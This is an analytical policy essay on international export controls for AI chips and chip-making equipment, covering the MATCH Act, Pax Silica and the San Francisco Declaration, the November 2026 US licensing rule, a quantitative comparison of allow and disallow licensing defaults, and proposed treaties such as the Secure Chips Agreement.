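Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that such cooperation will not last unless the United States acknowledges and offsets the uneven economic costs of its controls. Washington cannot slow China much without the countries that make memory chips and chip-making equipment, and firms in those countries depend heavily on Chinese customers. The 2023 decision was controversial in Japan because some politicians and business leaders expected it to anger Beijing and hurt Japanese exporters. The Netherlands is similarly exposed. According to Benson and Linafelter, ASML earned 27 per cent of its 2025 revenue in China and about 16 per cent in the United States.

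Supporters of tougher controls in Congress also think the costs are uneven, but they believe American firms bear too much of them. In spring 2026 they introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, which would extend American restrictions on chip-making equipment to allied suppliers, mainly ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. The sponsors say they want to close gaps that let China buy advanced tools from non-American suppliers at the expense of American ones. On this view, the United States should make its allies adopt the rules its own firms already obey, and need not offer them anything in return.

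The sales figures support the sponsors' point. In their 2024 financial years, ASML, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research each earned between 36 and 44 per cent of their revenue in China, so the allied firms were not clearly more exposed than Lam, an American firm under stricter rules. Compensation would also be hard to calculate. ASML's revenue from China in 2025 was still far above its level before the controls, so any loss would be an estimate of how much more it could have earned without them.

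Park's argument is more convincing about countries than about firms. The United States chose the policy, and it has a large chip-design industry that gains if Chinese competitors fall behind. The Netherlands has one dominant equipment maker and few firms that would profit from China's difficulties. Its government also has to worry about Chinese retaliation, which an American law would not prevent. Even if American equipment makers such as Lam Research have lost sales too, that does not give the Dutch a reason to go further.

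Park also notes that disagreement within the Trump administration over Nvidia's H20 sales to China made American resolve look doubtful. The problem grew in January 2026, when BIS opened the way for H200 sales. The United States now asks ASML not to sell China machines that make advanced chips, while it considers Nvidia's applications to sell China the chips themselves. Reagan put European manufacturers in a similar position in 1982, after letting American farmers resume grain sales to the Soviet Union. Compensating allies would not fully answer this objection, because they also need some assurance that Washington will not abandon the policy after they have given up sales.

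### The attempt to compel alignment

The MATCH Act would replace the private bargain with an American mandate, enforced by cutting off access to American-controlled technology. Benson and Linafelter doubt that allied governments can readily adopt binding rules, and they also think the timing is poor. The United States has imposed steep tariffs on European countries, and its president has repeatedly threatened to invade a NATO ally. Foreign governments might also fear that Washington would punish non-compliance by imposing more tariffs or withholding weapons and intelligence.

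They also have a commercial objection. China's main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, rely heavily on ASML's equipment, and a sudden end to deliveries or servicing would reduce their output. Demand from AI data centres had already raised memory prices by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. A law intended to help the United States in AI could therefore leave American cloud companies paying more for memory.

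Benson and Linafelter also argue that the United States should export more critical technology to China, because it loses leverage as China learns to do without foreign suppliers. That does not follow for lithography machines, because each new machine adds to China's capacity for years, while the machines already in Chinese factories need foreign parts and maintenance whether or not ASML sells any more. The Netherlands therefore already has considerable leverage, but would lose much of it by cutting off service, since Chinese firms would have a strong reason to replace ASML.

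Two other bills from the same spring would change who makes the American rules. The STRIDE Act would require the State Department to recommend uses of the foreign direct product rule to the Commerce Department. The Interagency Coordination and Export Control Act would let the State, Defense and Energy departments propose controls directly, so that Commerce could not delay them. The bills' sponsors think Commerce has been too slow. But an ally might find it harder to negotiate if it reached an understanding with one department and another could then propose a stricter rule.

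All three bills expire with the current Congress in early January 2027 unless they become law first. BIS can already end the December 2024 exemption without them, so the administration could apply much of the pressure the MATCH Act's sponsors want.

### Pax Silica

While Congress debated how to compel the allies, the State Department was recruiting partners for Pax Silica, a much wider and looser arrangement. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it in December 2025. According to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*, the arrangement aims to build a coalition that can compete with China in the supply chains behind AI, including minerals, energy and manufacturing as well as chips.

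Members join Pax Silica by signing a short statement of principles, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, in which they affirm, for example, that "a reliable supply chain is indispensable to our mutual economic security". The European Commission confirmed that the statement is political and not legally binding, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

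Membership grew quickly because joining commits a government to so little. Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition* reports that Argentina, Chile, Germany, Greece, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU were among those that joined at a June 2026 summit, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI attracted 35 countries. France was among the most vocal sceptics in Europe and, according to Tao, described Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe".

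It is unclear from published accounts whether Taiwan belongs to Pax Silica. *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, by Bean, counts it alongside 24 countries and the EU, while The National leaves it out of its list of members. Taiwan's role in an agreement on AI chips would matter more than that of most other members combined. Bean acknowledges the criticism that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and too centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, but considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

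### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 ten members signed a second, more specific text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. They were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Helberg told the Financial Times that the signatories had agreed to treat the security of critical technologies and the infrastructure behind them as a shared responsibility. The State Department said the declaration gave the coalition "a common baseline and a path to act on it", according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026).

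The signatories' common baseline is two definitions. Sensitive technologies are the goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing capabilities that AI supply chains need and whose theft or transfer could give a hostile actor military or intelligence advantages or undue economic leverage, or otherwise threaten security. Critical infrastructure covers ports, transport, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories agreed to work together to protect both, reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, and address economic coercion and trade practices that distort competition. They also called for stronger enforcement of their national policies against undue access to sensitive technologies.

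These definitions are far too broad to serve as an item list. An H100 is a sensitive technology under the declaration, but arguably so is a chemical used to make it, or an engineer's knowledge of how to assemble it. An exporter can work out a chip's TPP from a data sheet but can't measure "undue economic leverage" that way. The signatories also have no destination list, because they named no hostile actors, and they left licensing policy to each government.

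The declaration imposes no new tariffs or trade bans and no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Any specific measures depend on later decisions by the participants. If the Emirates let a local company resell American AI servers to a military laboratory in China, the company would be breaking American export rules, and the other signatories could complain that the Emirates had failed to enforce its own policies. But the declaration would give them no agreed way to establish a breach and no penalty to impose.

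The signatories proposed five working groups, which could produce more precise commitments. The groups would cover policies that encourage innovation, AI adoption across the economy, supply-chain cooperation, secure hubs for trade and industry, and the security and resilience of the technology. The security group seems the most natural place to negotiate a common list of chips. But most of the agenda concerns investment and growth, which attract governments that would hesitate to join an export-control pact.

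One American project would address diversion more directly than the declaration does. In August 2026 the State Department invited bids for the Silicon Highway, a cargo-checking system that would start in Panama. It would combine customs declarations, shipping records and cryptographic verification of cargo to identify suspicious shipments and speed others through. The department offered up to $50 million, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) found that the public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract, or establish how much of a planned $250 million Pax Silica fund Congress had approved or the department had spent.

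### Who signed and who did not

The United States, Japan and South Korea signed the declaration in San Francisco, but Taiwan and the Netherlands, the homes of TSMC and ASML, did not. An effective chip agreement would need these five places most. Helberg expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, but an article in a Chinese state newspaper on 24 November still referred to ten signatories. A Dutch signature would be politically useful to Washington, but it would not change the controls that the Netherlands already applies to ASML's exports under its own and EU law.

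Several of the other signatories matter mainly because they buy chips or because chips pass through them. Singapore is a major trading hub, and Qatar and the Emirates are building large data centres. The 2023 equipment deal had no such members because its purpose was to control a few manufacturers. An agreement on AI chips needs these countries as well as the supplier states, which can refuse direct sales to China but depend on officials elsewhere to notice resales.

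### China's objections

The declaration does not mention China, but Jiji Press reported in *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) that it was seen as a message to Beijing before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen four days later. China's foreign ministry responded that AI belongs to all humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs or draw ideological lines around it.

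Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state-run newspaper, published a longer response, *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation*. It argued that cutting China out of supply chains would raise costs, slow development, and deprive foreign companies of an important market. It also cited an Associated Press report that American export controls had helped China's chipmakers grow while weakening Nvidia's position in China.

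The warning about costs targets the same weakness Park identifies, since governments whose firms sell heavily to China have the most to lose from a stricter pact. The newspaper is less consistent about how much the declaration matters. It dismisses the signatories' principles as "feeble" and quotes a Spanish research institute's remark that the original declaration had no implementation mechanism, but it also accuses the signatories of turning supply chains into instruments of strategic competition. The text better supports the view that the declaration is weak, at least until the working groups produce something. The equipment controls have restricted China's chip industry far more than anything agreed under Pax Silica.

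### Singapore's week

Singapore's case shows that signing the declaration gives little protection against US export controls. Singapore signed on Sunday 15 November. The next day, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that made it one of five countries newly subject to a licence requirement for AI chips, as The Straits Times reported in *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule was in force by Thursday. None of the other four countries had signed the declaration, but the same rule restored the licence requirement for a group of countries that includes two more signatories, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

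A day after Singapore agreed to help protect American technology, it learned that many of its own companies would need Washington's permission to buy it. This did not break the declaration, which promises nobody licence-free chips. BIS considered diversion through Singapore a real risk, and a statement of principles would not prevent smuggling. The two decisions came from different departments, but together they gave Singapore's government little to show for joining. The 33 countries exempted in December 2024, by contrast, received a definite benefit for their cooperation on equipment.

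## Allow or disallow by default: United States rules on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

On 18 November 2026, a Singaporean cloud company could in practice buy H100s from an American exporter without any official deciding on the sale. From the next day, the exporter needed a licence. The item list stayed the same, but BIS had changed the default from allow to disallow for exports that no authority had decided on.

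Scher and Thiergart would let the default of an international authority depend on the risk, but they don't explain how to judge it. The American rules offer some evidence. An order of 10,000 H100s for a locally owned company would have met these defaults:

| Period | Buyer in France | Buyer in Malaysia | Buyer in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to January 2025 | Allow | Allow | Disallow |
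| AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, never enforced | Allow, once the buyer signs a certificate | Disallow | Disallow |
| May 2025 to November 2026, in practice | Allow | Allow | Disallow |
| From 19 November 2026 | Allow | Disallow | Disallow |

### Free trade except to listed countries

BIS's first AI chip rule, in October 2022, required a licence for sales to China and to certain companies on the Entity List. The agency believed that Chinese military and intelligence services could use even small numbers of advanced chips to design weapons, plan operations and monitor citizens. In autumn 2023, it extended the requirement to other countries, including Qatar and Saudi Arabia, and to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they were. Firms could sell to everyone else without a licence.

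If exports are allowed by default, a government has to identify dangerous buyers in advance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites credible reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. An exporter would apply for a licence for such a sale only if it knew who owned the buyer. Officials could not easily spot suspicious orders either, because they saw no applications for ordinary ones.

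### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration tried to solve this problem in its last days in office. The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, required a licence to send the more powerful AI chips (entry 3A090.a) to any country. BIS then relaxed the requirement for most buyers, by an amount that depended on which of three tiers their country was in.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A company with its headquarters in one of these places could receive chips there without a licence if it first certified that it would not resell them outside the tier, or rent outsiders enough computing power to train a very advanced model. Ten of the 27 EU countries were in tier 1, but Poland and Austria were among those left out. A German company that sent its servers to a Polish customer would have needed American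 permission, although the EU has no internal customs border.

Tier 3 was Macau and the D:5 countries, for which BIS kept its presumption of denial. Every other country was in tier 2, where the rules depended on quantity:

| Route for tier 2 | Limit in TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, for 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
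| The same, if the country's government gave security assurances | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Approved data-centre company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved data-centre company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* also puts the country cap at roughly 50,000 high-end chips. The cap applied to each country's total over the three years. Each application had to include a purchase order, so a buyer could not reserve part of the cap for later.

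A company could avoid the country cap by becoming a "validated end user". To qualify, it had to accept security conditions and pass a review by several American departments. According to *Advanced Compute Resources*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a validated company received its own allocation, and its chips no longer counted against the host country's cap. BIS set these allocations to keep each company about 12 months behind the cluster size that BIS expected the most advanced models to need.

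Companies from tier 1 could apply for a broader approval that let them build data centres almost anywhere, with limits on where they put their chips. An American cloud company with this approval and a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have placed at most 250,000 in countries outside tier 1, and at most 70,000 in any one of those countries.

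BIS covered the whole world so that officials would learn where the chips were and who used them, and could examine any sale that looked suspicious. The agency also thought some risk of diversion remained even when the buyer was an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls.

The rule combined the two defaults by letting small orders go ahead and making large ones wait for a decision. BIS also set caps in advance on how much it was prepared to approve. This would have spared officials many individual judgements. But the caps depended on a three-year forecast of how much computing power the best AI models would need, and such forecasts quickly become outdated.

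### Eighteen months without enforcement

Industry and allied governments protested. In May 2025, when exporters were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile, the regulations still required a licence for sales worldwide, and exporters outside the listed countries relied on BIS's promise not to enforce them.

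Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, describe a period of uncertainty about how far the promise went. In its guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS explained that the promise had never covered companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, because the licence requirement for those companies was older than the Diffusion Rule. An exporter who had assumed otherwise for a year might have broken the law many times.

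The Trump administration preferred to negotiate with buyers one at a time. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to AI chips from 10 July 2026, in line with a cooperation framework from May 2025. According to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026), BIS also moved the Emirates out of two restricted country groups and into group A:5, mostly close American allies. According to 3DTested's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs*, the administration also considered a more general bargain in which countries that wanted more than 200,000 chips might have had to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

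Because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, nobody knows whether the caps would have stopped much smuggling or how long buyers would have waited for approval. Allies protested against the disallow default even though it came with generous exceptions. The United States could impose the rule without a vote by its allies, but it still gave the rule up within four months.

### What China could buy

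The United States has disallowed exports of advanced AI chips to China by default since 2022, but the chips China could buy have changed several times because BIS kept changing its licensing policy. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for the H20. Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it $5.5 billion. In August the administration agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 if the government received 25 per cent, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

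This was a large step. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100 and 6.7 times that of the H20. It also has more memory bandwidth than either.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The reasoning is that Chinese companies would keep writing software for Nvidia's chips if they could buy them, and the sales would give Nvidia more money for research. Without access to those chips, the companies would buy from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

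IFP, a Washington policy institute, noted that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January, about 40 times the three-year cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for ordinary licences in Poland. The H200 also uses the same memory stacks as the newer B200. IFP calculated that if memory makers could not increase their output, producing 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s for the United States and its allies. Those B200s would have 1.7 times the total processing performance of the H200s. The supply conditions in the January rule partly address this concern, but they protect only customers in the United States.

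The orders seem to have led to few sales. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy with a licence and that there had been a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He attributed this to China's efforts to build up its own chip industry. He gave no figures, and he had an interest in playing down sales that many in Congress opposed. But if he was right, China's policy was limiting its H200 imports more than American licensing was.

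Bessent spoke after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting did not change the chip controls. The two presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI, but Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they remained divided over AI chips and export controls. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the newest American rule, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). The trade truce between the two countries runs until 10 January 2027, and the presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

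### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule that angered Beijing followed allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) reports allegations that Megaspeed passed more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Officials who searched its Indonesian subsidiary found server racks without graphics processors, which suggests that nobody had ever installed the chips.

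BIS, part of the Commerce Department, issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. This is unusual, and it matters to other governments because an ally that had spent months discussing chip controls with Commerce would not have been talking to the people who wrote the rule.

The rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its caps and its control on the weights of advanced AI models. Exporters no longer depend on a promise not to enforce those provisions, and the law again allows exports to most of the world by default. BIS restored the 2023 licence requirements for the listed country groups. The Emirates had left one of those groups in July, so the change matters less to them than to Qatar.

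BIS also extended the disallow default to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule describes them as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the sellers or buyers file the required reports, which Stan says are monthly. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia with AI chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one.

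One reason for the difference is that American authorities can inspect and punish a company at home much more easily than one abroad. But the exemption also gives American companies a commercial advantage in the five countries, and those countries' governments could reasonably suspect that this was part of the purpose.

The control on renting out computing power applies to data centres worldwide, including in France and Japan. Its threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for customers from Macau and the D:5 countries corresponds to this number of H100s:

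12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

So it takes 758 H100s to exceed the threshold, with a combined processing performance of 12,000,656. They would fit in 95 eight-chip servers, a small part of a modern data centre. IFP's figures imply that a B200 has a little over twice the processing performance of an H200, so about 335 B200s would also exceed the threshold. Each new generation of chips will reduce the number needed unless BIS raises the threshold.

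According to Morrison Foerster, BIS counts "linked data centers" together so that a company cannot stay below the limit by splitting its Chinese customers among them. These are sites connected by a network so that they can share work. The control also applies after delivery. If a data centre in Brazil bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rented 1,000 of them to a Chinese company, it would need a licence for the change of use. The usual allowance for small amounts of American content in foreign-made goods does not apply.

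Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, which use a lot of computing power but worry American officials less. Exporters and foreign governments can comment until 19 January.

The law firm Wiley points out in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the new rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position that renting out computing power is not an export, but does not reverse it entirely. BIS controls the chip because of how the data centre will use it. Congress has considered going further. Li reports in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026.

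The United States also warned the importing governments. Stan reports that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may penalise them with measures that include import restrictions and new licence requirements.

### The arguments for each default

Security analysts can make a strong argument for disallowing exports by default, because officials can release a wrongly held shipment the next month, while a buyer can use wrongly released chips for years. In the Megaspeed case, for example, Malaysia announced on 13 November that it was checking whether chips had been re-exported and whether any re-exports were lawful. If the allegations are true, Chinese firms already had the chips by then.

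Allowing exports to some countries by default also draws smugglers to them. After BIS restricted sales to China, Chinese companies bought chips through subsidiaries in other countries. A buyer who can no longer use Malaysia may now turn to a country that BIS has not listed. BIS can add that country too, but only after noticing the problem, so its list will always be somewhat behind. A worldwide licence requirement would leave such buyers no obvious country to turn to.

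However, a licence requirement works only if officials can recognise a bad application. Japan's trade ministry approved Toshiba Machine's sale because the company had described a different machine. Megaspeed's suppliers would have applied for permission to sell to a cloud company in Singapore or Indonesia, and the application might have looked ordinary, but an official would at least have seen how many chips one little-known company was buying.

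The industry argues that nearly all buyers are honest and that delay costs them money. AI chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so a data centre that waits six months for a licence loses part of what it paid for. A customer who cannot be sure of getting American chips may also design its systems around Chinese ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted part of this argument when it wrote the Diffusion Rule. It thought the world could not gain the full benefits of AI, including those in medicine, farming and education, unless trustworthy companies outside the United States could obtain large numbers of chips.

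Importing states also object that a disallow default makes their economic plans depend on officials in another country. Indonesia said it was reviewing the November rule and asking companies how it would affect operations and investment. Singapore described itself as "a trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies that used their association with the country to get round other countries' laws. Its honest companies now need licences because a few others may have done this.

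Thailand, unlike some importing states, was not hostile to the rule. Its vice minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said that the government had been prepared for it, did not want the country to become a transit point for chips bound for China, and would examine data centres more closely. Such a government might prefer a disallow default with a quick and predictable route to approval. The Diffusion Rule offered such a route by letting countries that gave assurances double their cap. The published accounts of the November rule describe nothing similar for the five countries.

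### Weighing the two kinds of mistake

A simple test shows what the two sides disagree about. Let p be the chance that an unreviewed shipment is harmful. If it is, allowing it causes a certain amount of harm. If it isn't, blocking it loses a certain benefit. Disallow is the better default if

p × harm > (1 − p) × benefit

or, dividing both sides by p and by the benefit, if

harm ÷ benefit > (1 − p) ÷ p

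If p is 2 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.98 ÷ 0.02, or 49. A harmful shipment must then do more than 49 times as much harm as a harmless one does good. The figure changes quickly with p:

| Chance that a shipment is harmful | Harm must exceed the benefit by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 |
| 1% | 99 |
| 2% | 49 |
| 5% | 19 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 4 |

If a diverted shipment does 30 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, the right default would be to disallow shipments to a country where 5 per cent are diverted and to allow them to a country where 1 per cent are. This supports treating Malaysia differently from France, as the United States now does, provided that the risk differs by that much. BIS has called the risk in the five countries higher than normal, but a defensible policy would need at least a rough estimate of how much higher.

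The test as stated is too hard on the disallow default, because it assumes that a blocked shipment never happens. Usually officials review it, approve most of the honest orders and catch some of the harmful ones. Let c be the share of harmful orders they catch, and d the share of the benefit that honest buyers lose through delays and mistaken refusals. A disallow default is then better if

c × p × harm > d × (1 − p) × benefit

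Suppose that p is still 2 per cent, officials catch half of the harmful orders, and honest buyers lose a tenth of the benefit. The required ratio then falls from 49 to 49 × 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 9.8. If a shortage of officials makes honest buyers lose half the benefit instead, the ratio rises back to 49. The case for a disallow default therefore depends heavily on how well the licensing office works. BIS has lost many experienced people, which weakens the case for giving it more of the world's orders to review.

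The size of an order also matters. A university can do useful research with 100 chips. A military laboratory that got hold of those chips could not train a leading AI model with them, but it might with 100,000. If harm grows faster than benefit as orders get larger, it makes sense to allow small orders and disallow large ones, as the Diffusion Rule did. The threshold has to apply to a buyer's total purchases over a year, or a smuggler could place many small orders.

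The harm is the hardest number to agree on. Someone who expects AI to decide the next war will put it at hundreds of times the benefit, while someone who sees a data centre as ordinary business equipment will put the two much closer together. American policy is inconsistent on this. Officials who license H200s for a company in Shanghai must believe that the benefits outweigh the harm, so it is hard for them to justify treating the same chip as a grave danger when it arrives through Malaysia. They can reply that a licensed buyer accepts security checks and has to list its remote users, while a smuggler may be supplying the army and can also deal in chips better than the H200. These are fair points, but they justify a smaller estimate of harm than supporters of a worldwide licence usually assume.

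### Who can block what

The United States can choose a default and change it within a week. Several states with a shared list would have to vote, and the effect of the default would depend on the voting rule. If decisions must be unanimous, any member can block an export when the default is to disallow, as in CoCom, or block a control when the default is to allow, much as Russia can under Wassenaar's consensus rule.

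Suppose that five chip-supplying states vote on each order. An ordinary order has a 90 per cent chance of winning each member's approval and a suspicious one has a 30 per cent chance, and the members decide independently. The chance that the order goes ahead is then:

| Voting rule | Ordinary order | Suspicious order |
|---|---|---|
| Disallow by default, unanimous vote needed to approve | 59% | 0.2% |
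| Allow by default, unanimous vote needed to refuse | over 99.9% | 83% |
| Simple majority decides | 99% | 16% |

The 59 per cent is 0.9⁵, and the 83 per cent is 1 − 0.7⁵. If the members must be unanimous, a disallow default would block two in five ordinary orders, and an allow default would let through most suspicious ones. A majority vote makes both errors much less often, and the default then matters only when members fail to vote in time.

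An allow default looks worse because real governments do not decide independently. The government whose company is selling the chips has a reason to support the sale. If a refusal must be unanimous, that government can block the refusal alone, whatever the other four think. The members would nominally share a licensing body, but each would still have discretion over its own exports.

A rule that disallows sales by default unless every member approves has the opposite weakness. South Korea could hold up a sale by Nvidia until a Korean company had a similar product to offer, as French officials accused CoCom's members of doing. The United States would probably find this hard to accept. It already has worldwide jurisdiction over most AI chips, so it would give other governments a veto over American sales but gain little new power to stop theirs.

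If an importing state such as Singapore joined an agreement that allowed exports by default and required unanimous votes, it could veto any control on itself. If the agreement disallowed exports by default, any other member could block a sale to Singapore's companies, even if Singapore voted for it. Governments like Singapore's would therefore have little reason to join an agreement with a disallow default unless it guaranteed them a certain quantity of chips or a decision by a fixed date.

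A deadline would soften a rule that disallows sales by default. The members could hold each large order for, say, 30 days and then let it proceed unless two of them had objected. No single member could block a rival's sale by staying silent, and the seller's government could not push a sale through alone. But the default after day 30 would be to allow, so an overworked licensing office would let through orders nobody had examined.

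The members would also need a default for new products. A performance threshold, such as a TPP of 4,800, automatically covers every faster data-centre chip that Nvidia designs later, without a vote. If the members instead listed chips by name, each new model could be exported freely until they all agreed to list it. But ordinary computers will eventually reach the threshold, and under a unanimity rule a single member could then refuse to raise it.

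## Proposed treaties with a shared licensing list for AI chips

Supplier states can use a shared licensing list to deny chips to a rival, as CoCom's members denied technology to the Soviet Union. This requires the cooperation only of governments that can supply the chips. Rivals can also share a list to limit the spread of chips to other countries, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear equipment. Both rivals must then take part, since either could otherwise sell to the countries that the other refuses. The proposals for AI chips rely on similar licences, registries and inspections for both aims, but China would be a target of the controls under the first approach and a participant under the second.

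### One building block among 37

Scher and Thiergart propose shared export controls in one row of a table of 37 mechanisms for locating the world's AI chips. A shared list would make the chips easier to find by keeping them in fewer countries. Governments would also declare their data centres, inspectors would count a sample of the chips there, and a registry would record every change of owner or location. Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run. The survey lists separate mechanisms for that check.

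The survey is mainly about how the United States and China could each check that the other was keeping an agreement on AI. The shared list would restrain both countries, so China has to be a member. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will among the great powers, so they do not need to explain why China would join. They also mention an alternative that needs no treaty with China. If the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and very tight security around its AI models, it could regulate the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. The export controls would then be used to deny chips to China, which would be a listed destination instead of a member.

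Countries on the destination list could still use AI. Scher and Thiergart point out that people can use chips over the internet, so a country without its own could rent computing power from a member. But the entry is a few sentences long and leaves open who would sit on the licensing authority and what a buyer would have to prove.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, supplier states would export large quantities of leading AI chips only to countries that meet the standards of a new International AI Agency. The proposal is modeled on Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which sets a similar condition for nuclear exports. Belfield thinks only five suppliers need to participate actively: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

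To qualify, a country would have to require its AI developers to notify the government before their largest training runs, protect their models against theft, report large data centres and share safety test results. The government would also have to track the chips in its territory. The agency would check the country's compliance, eventually by auditing data centres.

Because the country qualifies as a whole, the suppliers would depend on its officials to monitor each company. A certificate for Singapore would have covered every company there, including Megaspeed, the cloud company accused of passing chips to Chinese firms.

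Belfield expects the agreement to develop in four phases:

1. Suppliers give every leading chip a unique identifier and log its transfers in a registry. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start.
2. Each company that handles a chip becomes responsible for it until the next one takes over. Random audits look for missing chips, and the last recorded holder answers for any that have disappeared.
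3. Manufacturers build security features into new chips, for example to confirm a chip's location.
4. Suppliers withhold large quantities of chips from countries outside the agency's system.

Only the last phase makes access to chips depend on a country's AI regulation. The first three tighten existing export controls, and suppliers could stop there, with a better system for denying chips to China but no certification. Belfield sees this as an advantage, because governments can start now and decide about the treaty later. But an importing country that cooperates with the early phases has no assurance that certification will ever be offered.

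The suppliers already cooperate because they share American concerns about China and value their alliances with Washington, and the same motives would lead them to join. Belfield adds that a government with strict AI rules will not want another country to become a "compute haven", where developers can escape regulation. Importers would join to get chips, and would stay because those chips would soon be outdated and they would need new ones.

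The argument about compute havens works only if the suppliers have strict rules themselves. Belfield described a 2023 US executive order as an early step toward such rules, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The United States would need something comparable before it could credibly demand AI regulation from Brazil or Saudi Arabia.

One of the three objections Belfield considers is that countries that cannot buy chips will try to get around the agreement by smuggling them, training models with less computing power or building their own chip industry. Belfield replies that the existing controls already create these incentives, that smuggling is fairly small, and that Chinese self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. The allegations against Megaspeed make it harder to accept that smuggling is fairly small. The point about existing incentives is also incomplete, because the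 agreement would refuse chips to more countries than the present controls do, and each of them would have a new reason to smuggle.

Another objection is that the agreement would divide the world into countries allowed to have a powerful technology and countries that are not, a complaint critics have long made about the NPT. Belfield names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as buyers that might resent this, but offers little answer beyond noting that American controls already affect the whole world market. The Emirates have since negotiated licence-free access directly with Washington. If a member can make such deals, rich buyers have little reason to go through the agency.

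The third objection is that the agreement would antagonise China. Belfield responds that the agreement would treat China better than the existing controls, which cut it off from advanced chips, because China could regain access by giving verifiable assurances. But Belfield also expects the agency to consist of American allies without China, because of hostility between the US and China and Western fears of espionage. To regain access, China would then have to open its data centres to inspectors from an organisation run by its rivals. It also has less to gain than when Belfield wrote in 2024, since it can now apply to buy H200s without accepting inspections.

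The Secure Chips Agreement can therefore work without China as a way to deny others chips, and Belfield expects it to begin that way. But China's absence would leave a serious gap in any joint restraint, because Chinese chipmakers could supply countries the agency had turned down.

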